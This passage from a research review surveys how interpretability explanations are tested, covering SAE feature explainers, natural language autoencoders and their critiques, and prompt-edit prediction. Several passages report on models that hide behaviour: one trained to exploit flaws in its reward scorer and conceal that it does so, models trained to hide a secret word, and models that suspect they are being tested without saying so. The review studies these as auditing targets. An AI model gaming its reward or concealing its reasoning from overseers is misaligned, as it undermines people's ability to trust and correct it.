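| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, and on most tasks the experts did better still. The test therefore detects real structure, and memorized wording can't raise the score unless the grouping is right. But the calculation doesn't use the descriptions, so if three heads do the same job and an agent labels all of them "previous-token heads", they get the same score whether or not the label is true. Two heads can also look interchangeable because neither has much effect on the output. The test checks whether certain parts work alike,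 which is only one consequence of a good description. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### How far the results carry over

Built units may be too easy a test. FIND's subject functions begin as short phrases, so each has a short, exact description, which a real feature may lack. Programs for counting or sorting are also tidier than most of what a language model learns. *FIND* describes the benchmark as testing "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities.

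Failures on easy cases can still be informative. An explainer that overlooks South America, even though the exception has a familiar name and the prompt asks for exceptions, is unlikely to notice that a feature fires on every word beginning with "sta" except "state". This argument works only if the built case is easier in the respects that matter. FIND's agent started without any examples, while an explainer of SAE features normally gets dozens, so its result of 0.56 on subject functions is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The missed exceptions are stronger evidence, because ordinary activating examples leave out exceptions too.

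Success on built cases is a poor guide to success on real ones, at least in the one direct comparison. Khan and colleagues also ran their agent on a circuit with ten parts that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model. They established the parts' roles by intervention, and human raters judged the descriptions:

| Model | Quality on built networks | Llama: correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Quality on Llama |
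|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 |

The last column counts a partly correct description as half. Gemini had the best descriptions on the built networks and by far the worst on Llama. The Llama circuit contains parts whose outputs resemble the answer but have little effect on it, and Gemini often mistook them for causes. One circuit isn't enough to rank the explainers in general, and the raters weren't the same as on the benchmark. But the result does show that a built test can omit a feature of real networks that misleads an explainer.

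*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some of the network's neurons seem to follow rules about the board, such as responding to a particular diagonal pattern. The researchers fit decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the position, then turn the trees into readable rules that others can use to test an explainer. The network learned these neurons without anyone designing them. However, the rules are fitted rather than fixed in advance, so if a tree is slightly wrong, explanations will be tested against a slightly wrong description.

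*Pando* (2026) keeps the rule fixed but uses a more realistic network, a language model trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a chosen decision tree, using inputs with ten named fields. An agent sees ten random decisions, in some cases with the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict the model's decisions on new inputs. This tests an account of the whole model's behavior, not of one unit, and random inputs can again miss an exception. If one branch of the tree covers a sixteenth of the inputs, ten random decisions will miss it 52% of the time. An agent that knows every other branch but always gets this one wrong would still be right on about 94% of new inputs.

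## Explanations read directly from activations

Some newer methods train a language model to describe an internal vector directly, without a list of example passages. A few similar-looking passages therefore can't skew the description, but the model still has to learn what a good description is, and that training can introduce errors.

### Describing a feature from its direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, a language model reads a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". While it processes the last few tokens, the researchers add an SAE feature's decoder direction **d** to its activations at one layer:

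$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Training adjusts only the later layers so that the model completes the prompt with Neuronpedia's label for the feature. The model can then describe a new feature in a few words without searching through text.

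The Neuronpedia labels come from explainers that read a feature's top examples, so the model could learn the explainers' mistakes. The researchers inspected 200 random features from one dictionary. For 155 of them, the examples showed no coherent pattern. Another 22 had a wrong label, and only 23 (11.5%) had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The researchers therefore used a second model to keep only specific labels that fit at least seven of eight top examples. This should remove labels about the wrong subject, but not most labels that are only slightly wrong, because the filter uses no passages where the feature is inactive. The label "belt" fits every passage that contains "under someone's belt", so it could pass the filter and teach the model to give equally broad answers.

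The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 labels, produced labels that agreed with the reference labels for 52% of 1,000 unseen features. Agreement was 56% on 1,000 features whose labels had passed a stricter filter, and 80.5% on 200 features from the start of the dictionary, where good labels are more common. Without this training, the same model reached at most 2.5%, so it had learned to extract some information from the directions. Smaller models did much worse.

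Agreement is a lenient standard, however. The judge counts two descriptions as agreeing if one covers the other or if they are strongly associated, so "belt" would agree with "under someone's belt". The percentages therefore show how often the model finds roughly the right subject. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

The describing model also lacks information it needs for an exact description, because it receives the feature's direction but not the encoder weights and threshold that determine when the feature fires. A feature that fires on words beginning with "sta" except "state" may have nearly the same direction as one that fires on all such words. Tests on new text, including text where the feature does not fire, would still be needed to distinguish them.

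### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced reference labels with a test that a computer can run on any description. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, doesn't describe a feature. It describes the whole activation vector at one token, which may combine hundreds of features. A feature's description makes a claim about many inputs, whereas an NLA makes several claims about one moment in one text. A near miss is then a statement that comes close to what the activation contains but is false. The method has four steps:

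1. Run text through the target model and record the activation **h** at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. Give **h** to the verbalizer, a copy of the model, in place of a word in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets about it.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, a second copy that keeps just the layers up to the one where **h** was recorded. The reconstructor outputs a vector **ĥ**.
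4. Train both copies to reduce the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to smaller errors more likely.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) summarizes the result:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

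Always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries. So NLAs also begin with reference descriptions, which are another model's guesses.

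### What the descriptions get right

The researchers checked whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions alone. Recovery improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. In a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, which suggests that the information is mostly in the words' ordinary meaning.

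The descriptions also contain many false statements. They usually get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, the NLA incorrectly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA output for its themes and give more weight to repeated statements.

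Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the statements in the NLAs' descriptions. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly identified that the subject was a real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Even so, a model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

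A statement that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, which may contain an inference or a guess about the next words, though this is less likely to explain the invented names. Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported statements and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false statements in their NLAs stayed roughly constant. Better reconstruction did not make the statements more accurate in either study.

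NLAs have still been useful in audits, where getting the general theme right can be enough. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

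In another test, agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But when agents could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, they did well without the NLA, and adding it didn't help.

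### Two descriptions, one vector

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being true of it.

In their example, a description has two parts. One names the words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the state, and the second says what it does. Suppose that both parts are true, that the activation is (1, 0), and that the reconstructor produces the following vectors (the numbers are invented):

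| Description | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "sorry" | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |
| Words like "sorry", to soften bad news | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 |
| Words like "sorry", to estimate the reader's social class | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.02 |

The true and false accounts of the state's purpose score the same, and omitting the purpose scores slightly better, because the error depends only on where the words move the vector. An intervention could distinguish between the two accounts, since suppressing the state should make bad news blunter only if the state's purpose is to soften it.

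A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations well even when its text is false. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the initial summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably lowered the score when changed. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the activation contains. But the score stayed high after paraphrasing and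 fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

Dingeto also built small artificial models in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false words. For example, "mirror" might stand for a lamp. Paraphrasing an explanation may not expose such a code, because the paraphrase keeps the false claim. Dingeto exposed the codes with a separately trained reconstructor. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims affected the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% did with the new one, while true claims kept their effect.

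Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two of them. But if the reconstructor must guess a vector **u** of length 1, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{u}\rVert^2=2-2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

where **μ** is the average of the activations that remain possible. That average is (0, 0) with or without the statement, so the error is 2 either way and the verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

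Lek and colleagues also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "it is horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as (1, 0). In three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted statements from 78–84% to 61–73%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were. They note that the richer reward still doesn't guarantee that a description is faithful to the model's mechanism.

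### The reply from interventions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof. They warn that the verbalizer, as a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses to test by other means. They also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was too noisy to judge single claims. Šekrst and Geld respond that these claims were all about the input text, not about what a state does. Deleting false claims related to the text also harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning.

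The best evidence for the descriptions comes from editing them. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to fit "mouse" instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The rhyme in the next line changed to match about half of the time.

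In a second experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common. The edited words didn't name the new answer, so the steering wasn't simply promoting a word. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the answer, but point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case.

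This matters most for evaluation awareness, where a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 tokens of each response and counted the response if any of them showed this suspicion. The share of responses counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never voiced the suspicion. On ordinary coding sessions, the share was 4%. On the evaluations, it tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. But a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way, so "the model believes it is being tested" could be close but wrong. Telling the two apart would require prompts that look artificial but are clearly not tests, and natural-looking prompts that the model has reason to think are tests.

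For some purposes, identifying a state is enough. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. This task doesn't require explaining what the activation does, because the goal is to find the word, which is easy to check.

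Auditors have fewer ways to check an explanation when they suspect deception or a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports put claims about what a state does in a separate field and mark them as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The editing method could make such tests easier. If changing a claim doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the score doesn't support the claim. If the vector does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts.

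### Predicting the effect of an edit to the prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings help anyone predict what a model will do. Their system, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for surprising behavior and investigates its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

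Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. A predictor model reads the conversation and the claim, without the result, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an NLA, an SAE with automatic labels and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims:

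| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, more tokens per call and better prompts made no difference for Opus.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly toward "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

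In two cases from earlier runs, the predictor inferred that an edit wouldn't matter because the NLA's descriptions didn't mention what it changed, and this was right in only one of them. In that case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although that model can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the edit wouldn't matter. In the other case, Gemma had to write about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected", and it invented a story about charity. The NLA's description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor concluded that changing "crew" to "fans" wouldn't matter, but that edit removed the charity story.

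An accurate reading can also suggest the wrong cause. When a user asked about streamers' goals, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, which is a reasonable association because xQc is one, but Gemma was copying the default. The predictor wrongly lowered its estimate, from 0.56 to 0.32, of the probability that changing the default would matter.

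The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never how the two were related. A judge found an explicit causal statement for three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a causal link were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding them to a predictor that used the conversation alone changed the AUC by 0.001.

The descriptions may still be true despite this result, because an accurate account of what an activation represents may not help to predict the effect of an edit, especially if the conversation already contains the same information. The tools had done better earlier on models with an implanted secret or quirk, where a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt stands out. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part. In a blog post about the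 study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviors were simpler than those in safety audits, where the tools might work better. Even so, they consider causal claims based on these tools only suggestive for now.

The study also casts some doubt on how much NLAs help generate hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the Russian replies, and described only the behavior to two older Claude models. In each case, the correct cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. They recommend that future audits distinguish between what a reader could learn from the transcript and what only the tool revealed.
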